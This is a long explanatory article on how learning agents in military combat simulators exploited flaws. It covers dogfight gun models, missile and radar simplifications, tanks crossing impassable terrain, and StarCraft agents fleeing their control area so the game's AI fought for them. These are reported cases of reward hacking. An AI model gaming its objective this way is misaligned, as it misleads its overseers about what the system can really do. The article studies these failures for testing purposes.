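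The other two policies were "shooters". They were penalised for pointing away from the opponent, being in its gun's cone, or flying too low, and rewarded for having it in their own gun's cone. Pope and colleagues left out the term that favoured a position behind the opponent, and they note that the shooters therefore learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

The pointing penalty also gave the agent a strong incentive to aim precisely. The penalty is (θ/180)^(4/9), where θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and its opponent. This curve is steep near zero, so improving the aim from 10 degrees to 1 reduces the penalty about as much as turning the first 64 degrees toward the opponent after facing directly away.

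The aggressive shooter earned more reward for close shots, while the conservative shooter earned the same reward over most of the gun's range and so tended to hold a scoring position even when the damage was small. Both trained only from starts in which one aircraft already had the other in its zone, which gave them far more practice at shooting and being shot at than ordinary fights would have. The researchers also multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to make the shooting last longer.

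When Lockheed's team tested the policies separately, the aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head starts and the control-zone policy did better from neutral ones. The selector could switch between them during a fight. In 300 test fights against three opponents, the version that Lockheed entered in the final won 191, 183 of them with the gun. It won the other 8 because opponents flew below the hard deck, the simulation's minimum altitude. The agent therefore did not rely on luring opponents below that limit, an artificial rule that it might have exploited too.

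### How Heron beat Lockheed

Pope and colleagues write that their agent, Lockheed's, did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange in most of the championship fights, and that Heron's agent, Falco, usually finished with little health left. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. Inside 800 feet it appeared to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking.

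Under the damage formula, an attacker closing at 1,200 feet per second deals 0.81 damage if it breaks off at 800 feet, and slightly more than 1 if it holds on for the last quarter of a second of the pass. If both aircraft start with a health of 1, the one that holds on wins with about 0.19 left, which matches Lockheed's description.

Lockheed's team suspected that the tenfold health in training had caused the early break-off. A full pass at 1,500 feet per second removed only about 8% of that health, so a good position for the next exchange was worth more than a few extra hits. The team also hadn't told the agent how much health its opponent had left, so it could not recognise when it was about to win.

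Their published reward formulas suggest a further cause. The reward for a shot includes a factor that fades as the range drops below 1,000 feet, and at 800 feet less than 2% of it remains. The penalty for being in the opponent's cone stays at almost full strength down to about 500 feet. Between about 500 and 800 feet, Lockheed's agent could therefore gain almost no reward for shooting but still incur nearly the full penalty, although the simulated gun was at its most destructive there. The break-off should not be read as caution about collisions. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards designed by hand often encourage unintended behaviour, and here such a reward made the agent exploit the gun model less fully than Heron's did.

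Bell gave Aviation Week another explanation. Falco changed its controls about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to do so 50 times. A command that lasts a tenth of a second has to keep the nose steady until the next one, and Bell said the agent had to know where it would be over the next three seconds to keep an opponent in the cone. Rapid small corrections can make the nose tremble, and near the edge of a 1-degree cone a slight tremble interrupts the damage. Bell said Falco won many of its fights with Lockheed in the fractions of a second when both aircraft pointed at each other but only Falco had its target in the cone.

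This is hard to reconcile with Lockheed's higher shot count, unless each separate entry into the cone counted as a shot, in which case an unsteady nose would produce more of them. Both explanations may be partly right, since each describes damage that Lockheed's agent failed to deal during the same brief pass. The margins were so small that rounding differences between graphics processors sometimes changed who won in Lockheed's own tests.

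Heron trained Falco for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and network designs. Bell credited this variety with making Falco robust against any opponent. But all 102 agents used the same gun model, with the same errors.

### The fights against Banger

Banger flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. The display showed range, closing speed and both aircraft's health. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and the screen flashed red when the agent scored hits. The designers wanted the pilot to have much the same information as the agent, but a person cannot read gauges and correct the aim ten times a second. Banger also avoided the physical strain of hard turns, which favoured the human.

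DeMay and colleagues describe Falco's wins as quick kills at the merge against a pilot using normal F-16 tactics. Banger never fired a shot in the five fights, according to the Center for Public Integrity. After four losses, Banger said, "The standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working," according to The Next Web.

Banger changed tactics for the fifth fight, turning hard out of the plane of the attack and descending towards the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic, because Heron's agents had earlier flown into the deck in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had trained that fault out before the final, and Falco won again, though it took longer. The agents could not learn during the event, so a longer series might have given Banger time to find a tactic that worked.

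Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, with aggressive shots from the front and side. Two companies using different training methods arrived at much the same style of attack, which suggests that the style came from the simulator's rules. The similarity doesn't show that the style would work in the air, because an error in the gun model would have led both agents to it just as a real advantage would.

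### The missing training rules

Real pilots practise under two limits that the simulator lacked. They may not come within 500 feet of each other, and they may not shoot from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out every head-on attack. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the ACE programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

The separation rule alone would have removed the head-on attack. If two aircraft are on a collision course at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second and the target flies straight on, the attacker has to start a 9 g turn at about 2,800 feet to miss by 500 feet. At that distance the target has only just entered the zone and has taken almost no damage.

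These are rules for training, and an enemy has no reason to obey them. But the Center for Public Integrity notes that the 500-foot separation rule also has a practical use in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. The rule therefore partly guards against a physical danger that the simulator left out. It also reflects the value of a pilot's life. That consideration matters less for an uncrewed aircraft, although a commander would still have to decide whether a kill was worth losing the aircraft.

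Banger said that pilots who train under such rules form habits and might not be comfortable risking a collision or taking a high-aspect shot, and that "the AI would exploit that". So the 5–0 score partly reflects the pilot's habit of following real-world rules that the agent had never been trained under.

### What the participants concluded

Javorsek was suspicious of the result. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and that there were "some peculiar behaviors in the engagement". He also said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". In DARPA's announcement of the result, he praised the agent's skill in "this limited environment". His doubts carry some weight because he perhaps had the most to gain from a clean success.

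DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, was less careful. In a speech opening the final, before Falco had flown against Banger, he said the tools were ready for designers of weapons systems to use. DeMay and colleagues, who had built the simulator, concluded that the top agents could beat expert pilots, but "with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information".

Banger, the pilot, was more enthusiastic about the head-on attack, saying of a future autonomous aircraft fighting a single enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". Banger and Javorsek could both be right, since an uncrewed aircraft may have good reason to take shots that pilots avoid, and the simulator may still have made those shots look much more reliable than they are.

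Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Heron analysed its agent's flights with a tool called TacView and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find performance problems. A team in a contest naturally looks for reasons why its agent loses. A tester who uses the same agent as an opponent also has to check whether its wins should count, which the contest did not reward teams for doing.

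### From the simulator to the X-62A

ACE then moved to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A or VISTA, with safety pilots aboard to take over if necessary. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with small drones. In December 2022, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI (which had bought Heron Systems the year before) flew the jet over several days. Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, says the tests took place within a 17-hour period.

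The agents in these first flights fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not list the differences, so outsiders can't tell what caused them.

The X-62A is also an unusual aircraft to compare with a simulator, because its software can change how it responds to the controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says it can mimic other aircraft and was set to behave like an F-16 in these tests. The agents therefore flew in real air with a real engine, but a program produced part of the aircraft's response. The flights were still a much stronger check of the flight model than another run in JSBSim would have been.

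A group from the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that joined ACE in 2022 achieved live autonomous flight within six months of starting work, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. According to the same paper, the VISTA did not yet use real-world sensors, so the early flights did little to test how agents would cope without perfect state information.

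Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* recounts that pilots soon found the agents too aggressive in closing for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range. Engineers added the rule as a constraint in training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. This is the closest thing in the public record to a live test of Falco's style. The engineers trained out some of the aggression because it made live fights hard to manage, and the episode gives no evidence about whether the shots would have hit.

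### Dogfights with a real opponent

In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first, to build confidence in its safety, and then attacked. Defense News points out that the 2020 agents had not learned to follow combat training rules or safety guidelines, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The agents in the X-62A had to follow such rules.

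The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI had won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, which did not depend on the AI's win rate.

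The fights included nose-to-nose passes, but the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. This is probably the closing speed, equal to 1,760 feet per second. Under the gun model of the 2020 trials, a head-on attack at that speed that stops at 2,000 feet deals about 0.11 damage, or 16% of the damage of a full pass. The other 84% comes from closer ranges, which the live aircraft never entered. The flights showed that an AI agent can safely fly a real jet towards another at high speed, but they did not reproduce the part of the attack that won the trials.

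The flights also did not test the gun. Hits in a practice dogfight have to be inferred from the aircraft's positions. If a computer does this with a zone like the one in the trials, it repeats the zone's errors, even when the aircraft are real. To check the gun model, engineers would need data on how widely actual shells spread, how long they take to arrive, and how many strike a small target that approaches head-on. They could collect much of this by firing at towed or uncrewed targets, without any AI in the cockpit.

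### Real sensors and standard F-16s

Tests in 2026 began to remove the advantage of perfect state information. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents flew the X-62A on 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights that April, using data from an infrared sensor. Such a sensor detects a target by its heat and measures its direction much more accurately than its distance. Agents trained on exact positions would have to learn to work with less information. Steering towards another aircraft is also much easier than holding it within 1 degree of the nose, so these intercepts do not show that an agent relying on real sensor data could aim a gun as Falco did.

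Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force, in a parallel programme, tested stronger safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The next round of upgrades is due to add a radar.

Engineers can also use flight data to improve the simulator. Lockheed tested a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A, and The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its engineers could debug the agent and test updates within hours. Lockheed calls the method "real-to-sim transfer" because lessons from live flight go straight into software development. This can correct simulator errors that show up in flight, but not errors in how the simulator models a weapon that is never fired.

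In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The agency plans to use a group of these aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, where several agents will fight together beyond visual range. The gun hardly matters at those distances, and the outcome depends on how well the simulator represents missiles and radar.

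## Missile and radar models in long-range air combat

A cannon shell reaches its target in about a second, but a long-range missile shot takes two to four minutes of simulated time (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024, *BVR Gym*), which the target spends trying to escape. A simulator of such fights has to represent what each side can see, when it may fire, how the missile flies and whether it destroys a target it reaches. BVR Gym and BVR Sim, two open simulators of combat beyond visual range (BVR), simplify all of this. A learned opponent could exploit any of these simplifications, but the papers that introduce the simulators report no agent that did.

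### From detection to escape

An engagement starts when a radar detects another aircraft, often tens of kilometres away, and begins to track its position and speed. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) names the steps that follow. A pilot who chooses to fight commits to the target, fires, and then supports the missile by helping to guide it until its own radar seeker switches on. If an enemy missile approaches, the pilot either breaks (makes a sudden defensive manoeuvre) or aborts (flies away). Escaping can conflict with supporting the missile, because turning away early may leave it without guidance.

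*PoKER* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a missile's maximum range, at which it can reach a target that does nothing to avoid it, from the closer no-escape zone, where it should hit despite most attempts to evade it. Between the two, whether the missile hits depends largely on what the target does.

Many missiles climb after launch because thin air slows them less, and a target can dive to bring the missile back into thick air. Air at 3 kilometres is more than twice as dense as at 10, so a missile at the same speed meets roughly twice the drag. Scukins and colleagues' agent learned to dive and fly away from the launch point, a tactic pilots also practise. The extra drag on the missile is a physical reason to believe the tactic works.

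### How BVR Gym and BVR Sim differ

Both simulators use JSBSim, the flight model from the AlphaDogfight Trials, so they differ mainly in weapons and sensors. Sun and Tan released the newer one in August 2026 (*BVR Sim*).

| Part of the fight | BVR Gym (2024) | BVR Sim (2026) | What a learned opponent could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flight | Accelerates to about Mach 4, climbs, then steers by one guidance law | Includes fuel burn, thrust, drag and turning limits, with several missile types and a multi-stage guidance option | Escapes that work only against the modelled missile |
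| Launch | Automatic once conditions are met | The agent asks to fire, and the simulator picks a tracked target and an available missile | Shots that need little judgement about when to fire or at whom |
| Radar | The enemy's position is always known | Detection and locks, with radar settings for different aircraft | In BVR Gym, a target that can never hide |
| Electronic warfare | No interference | Incomplete | Long-range tracks that jamming would break |
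| Terrain masking | None described | Incomplete | Sight of a target behind a hill |
| Countermeasures | None described | Incomplete | Hits that decoys would have prevented |

A simulated radar that never loses its target could mislead a test in two ways. First, an opponent can plan a long attack around information that a real radar might lose halfway through. Second, a learned opponent has no reason to learn manoeuvres for breaking a track, so the test never shows how the system under test copes when its target disappears. One such manoeuvre is the notch, in which an aircraft flies at right angles to a radar so that its echo is hard to separate from the ground's. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the notch among its agents' ten actions.

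A real radar also gives its user away, because other aircraft can detect its signal. If a simulation leaves this out, an opponent can keep its radar on all the time without that risk. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, reviewed 24 groups of studies and found that half included weapons, but only a few dealt with the choice of when to use radar and countermeasures.

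BVR Gym tells the agent where an enemy missile was launched but not where it is now, because an aircraft's radar will usually not detect something so small at long range. Li and colleagues, by contrast, give their agents the incoming missile's distance, direction and approach speed. An opponent with that information can time its turn to the missile's arrival, which a pilot with only a launch warning could not do. In BVR Gym's one-against-one fights, the agent also decides only once every 10 seconds. A missile at Mach 4 covers about 12 kilometres in that time, so the agent could not time a last-second dodge even if it knew the missile's position.

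Scukins and colleagues automated missile launch to shorten training, since an agent that can fire at any moment wastes many missiles before it learns anything. But an opponent could learn to bait an enemy that fires by a fixed rule. It would fly just inside launch range, turn away as soon as the enemy fires, and outrun the missile. Each aircraft carries two missiles, so two successful baits would disarm the enemy. Whether this is an exploit depends on whether the real system under test also fires by such a rule.

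The training results don't show whether this happened. At first the scripted enemy regularly shot the agent down with its first missile. Later the agent learned to dodge that missile, the enemy used its second more often, and the agent won more fights than it lost. Both aircraft started from the same positions every time and the enemy always followed the same script, so the agent may have learned only how to win that particular fight.

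### Evasion tuned to one guidance law

BVR Gym's missile steers by proportional navigation. It turns in proportion to how fast the line from missile to target is rotating:

a = N × V × ω,

where a is the sideways acceleration, N a constant, V the closing speed and ω the rotation rate of the line. If the line doesn't rotate while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile flies straight on.

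Changing a missile's guidance law can considerably change its flight time and impact speed. Sun and Tan describe a missile launched from 16.21 nautical miles (30 kilometres) at an F-16 in straight flight. With proportional navigation, it hit after 36 seconds at Mach 1.35. With BVR Sim's multi-stage guidance, which includes a climb, it hit after 28 seconds at Mach 1.71. A fighter covers more than 2 kilometres in those 8 seconds, and the faster missile arrives with about 60% more kinetic energy for following a turn. An opponent that had learned to escape a missile using proportional navigation might therefore not escape one using multi-stage guidance. The original trajectory records are missing, and Sun and Tan treat this single case only as a rough check.

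*Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) tests a learned evasion policy when the missile's guidance law changes after training. A simulated F-16 learned to evade missiles that used proportional navigation, with a navigation constant N between 3 and 5, and escaped 80.89% of the time. Against augmented proportional navigation, which adds a term for the target's acceleration, the same policy escaped 75.63% of the time, so the missile hit over a quarter more often.

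Most of the learned skill therefore carried over to the new law. The drop of 5 points may mean that the policy had relied on the old law, or only that augmented navigation is harder to escape. Niu and colleagues point out that augmented navigation demands less acceleration near the end, which leaves the missile more in reserve for the final turn. A second policy trained against the augmented law would help separate the two explanations. If it also escaped about 76% of the time, the harder law would account for the drop.

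The two tests also share assumptions that changing the guidance law cannot check. In both, the aircraft can observe or estimate the missile's position and velocity, and the simulation stops after 25 seconds. A missile flying at 800 metres per second that starts 15 kilometres behind an aircraft fleeing at 280 metres per second needs about 29 seconds to catch it, if both hold their speed. If an unfinished chase counts as an escape, the aircraft can survive some shots by flying straight until the simulation ends. That may be realistic, because real missiles run out of energy, and Niu and colleagues designed part of their strategy to use up the missile's effective time. But the outcome of some fights then depends on the time limit, so a tester would need evidence that the limit is realistic.

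How a simulator defines a miss also matters. Niu and colleagues also trained a comparison policy whose final reward jumps from about zero to 4,000 when the missile's closest approach exceeds 10 metres. In one test the missile came within 20.37 metres, and they describe it as successfully avoided. Many real warheads explode near the target without touching it, so the danger falls gradually with distance. If a simulator uses a sharp cutoff instead, an opponent can learn to pass just outside it.

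### Rewards without a realistic probability of kill

The probability of kill is the chance that a shot destroys its target. If the simulated value is wrong, an agent can learn to take implausible shots even with an ordinary reward for hitting.

Suppose an opponent can fire from 60 kilometres, where a missile would really destroy its target 10% of the time, or close to 30 kilometres, where it would do so 60% of the time. Closing in carries a 20% risk that the enemy shoots first and wins. A kill earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. Ignoring whatever happens after the shot, the two choices are really worth

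- far shot: 0.1
- close shot: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28

so the opponent should close in. Now suppose the simulator counts a kill whenever the target is within maximum range, as the dogfight simulator did with its gun. The far shot is then worth 1, and the close shot 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training picks the far shot. A system under test that would survive nine such shots in ten now loses every time.

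BVR Gym and BVR Sim both simulate the missile's flight instead of using such a crude rule, but a milder error can have the same kind of effect. If the simulated missile keeps too much speed at long range, long-range shots appear more effective than they are, and training shifts towards them.

A reward for launching is worse, because the agent collects it even when the missile has no chance of reaching its target. A penalty for launching helps only to the extent that the simulator's hit rate is accurate. If a kill earns H points and a launch loses c points, a shot raises the agent's expected score when its simulated probability of kill is above c/H, ignoring the value of saving the missile. With H = 10 and c = 1, the threshold is 10%. If the simulator overstates the probability fivefold, any shot with a true probability above 2% exceeds that threshold.

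PoKER, the model by Dantas, Costa and colleagues, estimates the probability itself. In outline,

P(kill) = Σ P(m) × L(d_m),

where the sum runs over the manoeuvres m that the target might make, d_m is the distance by which the missile would then miss, and L is the warhead's chance of destroying the target at that distance. The estimate takes account of how far the target may turn and how long its pilot may take to react. It still comes from simulated launches of a missile model to which access is restricted, so errors in that model carry over.

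Such an estimate also assumes typical targets, and the system under test may evade missiles better or worse than they do. A tester would do better to simulate the missile's flight against the system's actual manoeuvres and use a probability only for the warhead's effect at the end of the flight.

### Wasted missiles and map boundaries

Several research groups have designed rewards to discourage wasteful firing. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024), the aircraft has one missile and loses 6 points for launching it. It earns the final reward only if the missile hits, and nothing for destroying the enemy by ramming. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the reward for a kill depend on how much ammunition is left. BVR Sim offers penalties for launching and for firing again at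 the same target. These rules show what the designers wanted to prevent, but they aren't evidence that an agent ever did it.

Other designs, such as that of Li and colleagues, have no reward term for missiles used. Their agent gains 1,000 points for a victory and loses 1,000 for a defeat, before weighting, so a win with the last missile is worth as much as a win with the first. The agent knows how many missiles remain and can learn to save one for later in the same fight, but it has no reason to finish with any left. A commander who expects a second wave of aircraft would prefer to win with missiles to spare, so the flaw is in the reward and not in the missile model.

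The same reward penalises an agent whenever it detects an incoming missile. The penalty depends on the missile's distance but not on whether the missile can still reach the agent, so an opponent could drive the agent away with shots that have no chance of hitting. Real pilots also fire at long range to put an enemy on the defensive, so a tester could not dismiss every long-range shot as an artifact. The tester would have to judge whether the system under test has good reason to turn away.

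In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), each aircraft has five missiles and five defensive countermeasures. A launch requires a lock, which depends on range and angle, and the missile works only if the lock continues after firing. These conditions are stricter than a simple range rule, but the simulator ignores invalid launch commands without penalty. An agent could therefore send a launch command at every step and fire at the first permitted moment without learning when a shot is possible.

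Opponents can exploit map boundaries, which don't exist in real air combat. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which models guns but not missiles, counts an aircraft that leaves the map as destroyed, and a team wins when all its opponents are destroyed. An opponent could therefore win by driving enemy aircraft off the map.

The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the combat area. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics* sets the penalty so high that an agent which destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary still ends with a negative score. This teaches agents to stay inside, but it may also make the boundary more useful to opponents. An agent trained with such a large penalty has less room to manoeuvre near the boundary, and an opponent could learn to pin it there.

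### What fighter pilots recognised

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, November 2026) reports that Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of learned agents recognised tactics from their own training. They identified mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting. The fights were between two pairs of simulated F-16s, each aircraft carrying six missiles, and began head-on with the sides 20 to 60 nautical miles apart.

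The agents were not told to cooperate, but they earned reward as a team for pointing at their enemies while the enemies pointed away, with an extra term for speed. In earlier informal tests, the researchers had rewarded each aircraft separately, and the agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. This unwanted behaviour came from the reward, not from an error in the simulator.

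The pilots' judgement is useful evidence about movement, because experienced pilots would probably have noticed if the agents had won by circling at the edge of the map or flying through each other. It is weaker evidence that the agents discovered sound tactics independently. Dantas and colleagues based the reward on what pilots call collective situational awareness, so some of the resemblance was built in. The paper also does not describe a comparison in which pilots judged learned and scripted flights without knowing which was which.

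We can learn very little about the weapon model from the judgement. The reward contained no term for launching a missile or destroying an aircraft, and the researchers leave a probability-of-kill term to future work. The learned policy chose only heading and speed, at a constant altitude of 25,000 feet, so it could not dive to slow a missile. An older set of hand-written rules still handled reactions to threats. A pilot watching the recording sees two aircraft close in from different sides, which looks the same whether the missile at the end has a 10% or a 90% chance of success.

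Errors in a weapon model can also be hard to notice when the aircraft use familiar tactics. If a simulator's missiles are too effective at long range, two aircraft may still approach in a textbook formation and then fire from much too far away. To find the error, a reviewer would need to compare the range, speed and target's movement at each launch with real missile data. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the behaviour against real flight data, and that using opponents that do not adapt may have made the policy too specialised.

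### Moving agents into VR-Forces

Another way to look for simulator errors is to move a trained agent into a different simulator. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected their agents to VR-Forces, a tactical simulator that defence organisations use. VR-Forces did not support training, so they trained the agents in their own JSBSim environment and then linked the two programs through a standard network protocol. People can now fly with or against the agents from a simulated cockpit.

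JSBSim can keep calculating the aircraft's motion and send the result to VR-Forces, or the agent can send its commands to VR-Forces, which then calculates the motion. The first arrangement keeps any errors in the original flight model, so only the second tests whether the agent can still fly and fight when another program calculates its aircraft's motion.

In their account of training, Selmonaj and colleagues report that the agents won 80% of ten-against-ten fights, but they report no win rate for VR-Forces. The group's related paper, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat*, says that its experiments used only the group's own, much faster environment. Neither paper compares performance before and after the transfer. The transfer shows that the connection works, but not how much of the agents' success depended on the first simulator.

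Sun and Tan's results suggest that the difference could be large. They trained a policy on an F-16 in BVR Sim and had it fly an F-22. With flight-control settings made for the F-22, it won 80.11% of 960 fights. With the F-16's settings, it won none. Only the software that turned commands into movement had changed. A fall in performance in VR-Forces alone would therefore not show that the agents had been exploiting JSBSim, because a mismatch in the controls could produce the same result.

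Gorton and colleagues describe what is needed to move a trained agent to a new simulator. The new simulator has to supply the information the agent learned to use and accept its commands in the right form, and the training simulator has to capture the flight behaviour that matters in the new one. Researchers prefer lightweight simulators for training because learning needs so much data, but this makes a large gap between the two simulators more likely.

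Selmonaj and colleagues are developing a way to train agents directly inside VR-Forces, at about 10 steps a second in each parallel copy. That would remove the transfer problem, but the agents could then learn to exploit errors in VR-Forces instead.

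## Ground battles: impassable terrain and escaping the simulator's control

Terrain affects ground forces far more than aircraft, so a simulator of ground combat needs rules for where each vehicle can go. In experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, agents discovered that a flaw in these rules let tanks drive over ground that should have stopped them. In a research benchmark built on StarCraft II, agents won by leaving the area in which they were in control, exploiting a flaw in the software that connected them to the game.

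### The TigerClaw scenario

The Army laboratory's agents fought a battle called TigerClaw, which Army experts wrote for a captains' course at Fort Moore, Georgia. *COA-GPT* (2024), a later study that used the same scenario, describes the mission as an attack by a cavalry task force across the Thar Thar Wadi, a dry river bed, to seize a position called Objective Lion. The attackers, known as Blue, have Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, mortars and aircraft. The Red defenders have mechanised infantry, artillery and anti-tank missiles. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), the wadi has only two viable crossing points. Blue's ground forces therefore have to use one of these narrow crossings, and Red can prepare for both.

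Goecks and colleagues built the battle in two simulators. For the StarCraft II version, they drew a map with an impassable wadi and adapted the game's science-fiction units, so that a siege tank represented armour and a flying Banshee represented army aviation. They scaled weapon ranges from public sources but estimated each unit's damage and health to keep the fight challenging for both sides, so casualties in this version are a poor guide to real losses.

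The StarCraft II reward gave Blue 10 points for crossing the wadi and took 10 away if it retreated. Blue also gained 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed. Without the penalty for retreating, a force could collect points forever by driving back and forth across the river bed.

The second simulator was OpSim, which Cole Engineering Services designed to connect to the Army's command software and compare battle plans. Blue earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and half a point for damaging one, with equal penalties for its own losses. At every step, it also lost 0.01 points per kilometre from its goal.

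### Tanks on impassable ground

In early experiments, the agent exploited a simulator flaw that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. Goecks and colleagues do not say which simulator had the flaw or where the tanks crossed. The tanks most likely crossed the wadi, since it was the main obstacle on the map.

Either reward would have encouraged the behaviour. In the StarCraft II version, Blue is likely to lose some units if it forces a defended crossing, and losing one cancels the 10 points for getting across. Tanks that cross somewhere undefended keep the full bonus. In OpSim, the behaviour reduces the distance penalty. If the detour to a proper crossing keeps a unit 5 kilometres farther from its goal for 100 steps, Blue loses 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 5 points, as much as it gains by destroying five enemy units.

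OpSim's agents also had one command that turned a unit towards its goal and another that moved it forward. Repeating the two sends a tank straight towards its goal, whatever lies in between. If OpSim was the simulator with the flaw, an agent could have found the flaw by chance early in training.

Ordinary use of a simulator might never reveal such a flaw. A human planner who sees a barrier on the map sends tanks to the crossing points and has no reason to check whether the barrier works. OpSim's rule-based commander, which military experts wrote from doctrine, probably does much the same.

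The flaw could ruin a test of an autonomous system that defends the wadi. A sensible defender concentrates its forces at the two crossings, but an opponent whose tanks can cross anywhere goes around those forces. Developers who trusted the result might spread the defence along the whole river bed, which would weaken it at the only places where a real enemy could cross.

Terrain errors can also arise when map data is converted for the simulator, before anyone writes a movement rule. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2025) describes ReLeGSim, a simulator of battalion-level ground combat that turns elevation data and satellite images into a grid of terrain types. The agent can choose only destinations that the terrain allows, so it cannot order a tank into ground marked as impassable. But a ditch much narrower than a grid cell could disappear in the conversion,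 and the agent could then drive across it.

### How the flaw stayed hidden

Goecks and colleagues write that researchers often discover this kind of exploitation only when they study the trained policy carefully. The logs look normal unless someone compares a tank's path with the map. Researchers do watch the reward during training, but from that alone the commander would have seemed to be improving. The team found visualization tools essential for uncovering unintended behaviour and wanted better ones to explain the details of a commander's actions and plans.

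They also concluded that reinforcement learning can help people find and repair a simulator's faults. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the laboratory and OpSim's maker, also proposes using learning agents to stress-test simulation models. The terrain flaw supports the idea, but only for errors that bring the agent more reward. If the simulator had wrongly stopped tanks on firm ground, the agent would have learned to go another way, and nobody would have seen anything strange.

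### What the later agents achieved

In StarCraft II, the laboratory trained agents on 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent and tested them on 100. The agents scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer Blue units. The human fought only 10 battles, so the small difference in score is weak evidence that the agents were better.

The OpSim results were more striking. Over 100 test battles, Blue lost an average of 0.4 units under the learned commander and about 4 under the rule-based one, while Red's average losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The learned commander fought only with its tank and Bradley companies and kept its vulnerable units out of contact, which is a believable tactic. Still, any benefit it got from errors in the simulator would count towards these results. Goecks and colleagues don't describe fixing the terrain flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether a fix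 changed the results.

Park and colleagues later trained an OpSim agent for two weeks on about a million battles and made videos of its policy at several stages. After 30,000 battles, it had learned to attack with Apache helicopters. After 420,000, its tank company was calling for artillery fire, and after about a million, it had found an alternative northern route. Given what the earlier agents had done, someone should check a new route like this against the terrain map.

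All these agents commanded the attacking side, mostly against scripted enemies, but the same training can produce a Red opponent. Park and colleagues were already working on one, and had found the results harder to analyse when both sides were learning.

### Handing the battle to the game

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark for teams of cooperating agents, with 14 small battles. A separate agent controls each friendly unit and sees only what is near that unit. The agent can move the unit in four directions, attack an enemy within range or stop. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, commands the enemy army. The agents lose if time runs out.

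Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate progress such as damaging an enemy. The reward rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". Outside it, StarCraft II's own AI, which Foerster called "pretty competent", took command of their units and fought for them.

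Running away was much easier to learn than fighting, because a unit can leave the area by moving repeatedly in one direction. To win a battle, several agents with only partial views have to concentrate their fire on one enemy after another, without wasting shots on enemies already about to die. An untrained team rarely manages this by chance, but it gets a capable commander as soon as it wanders out of the area.

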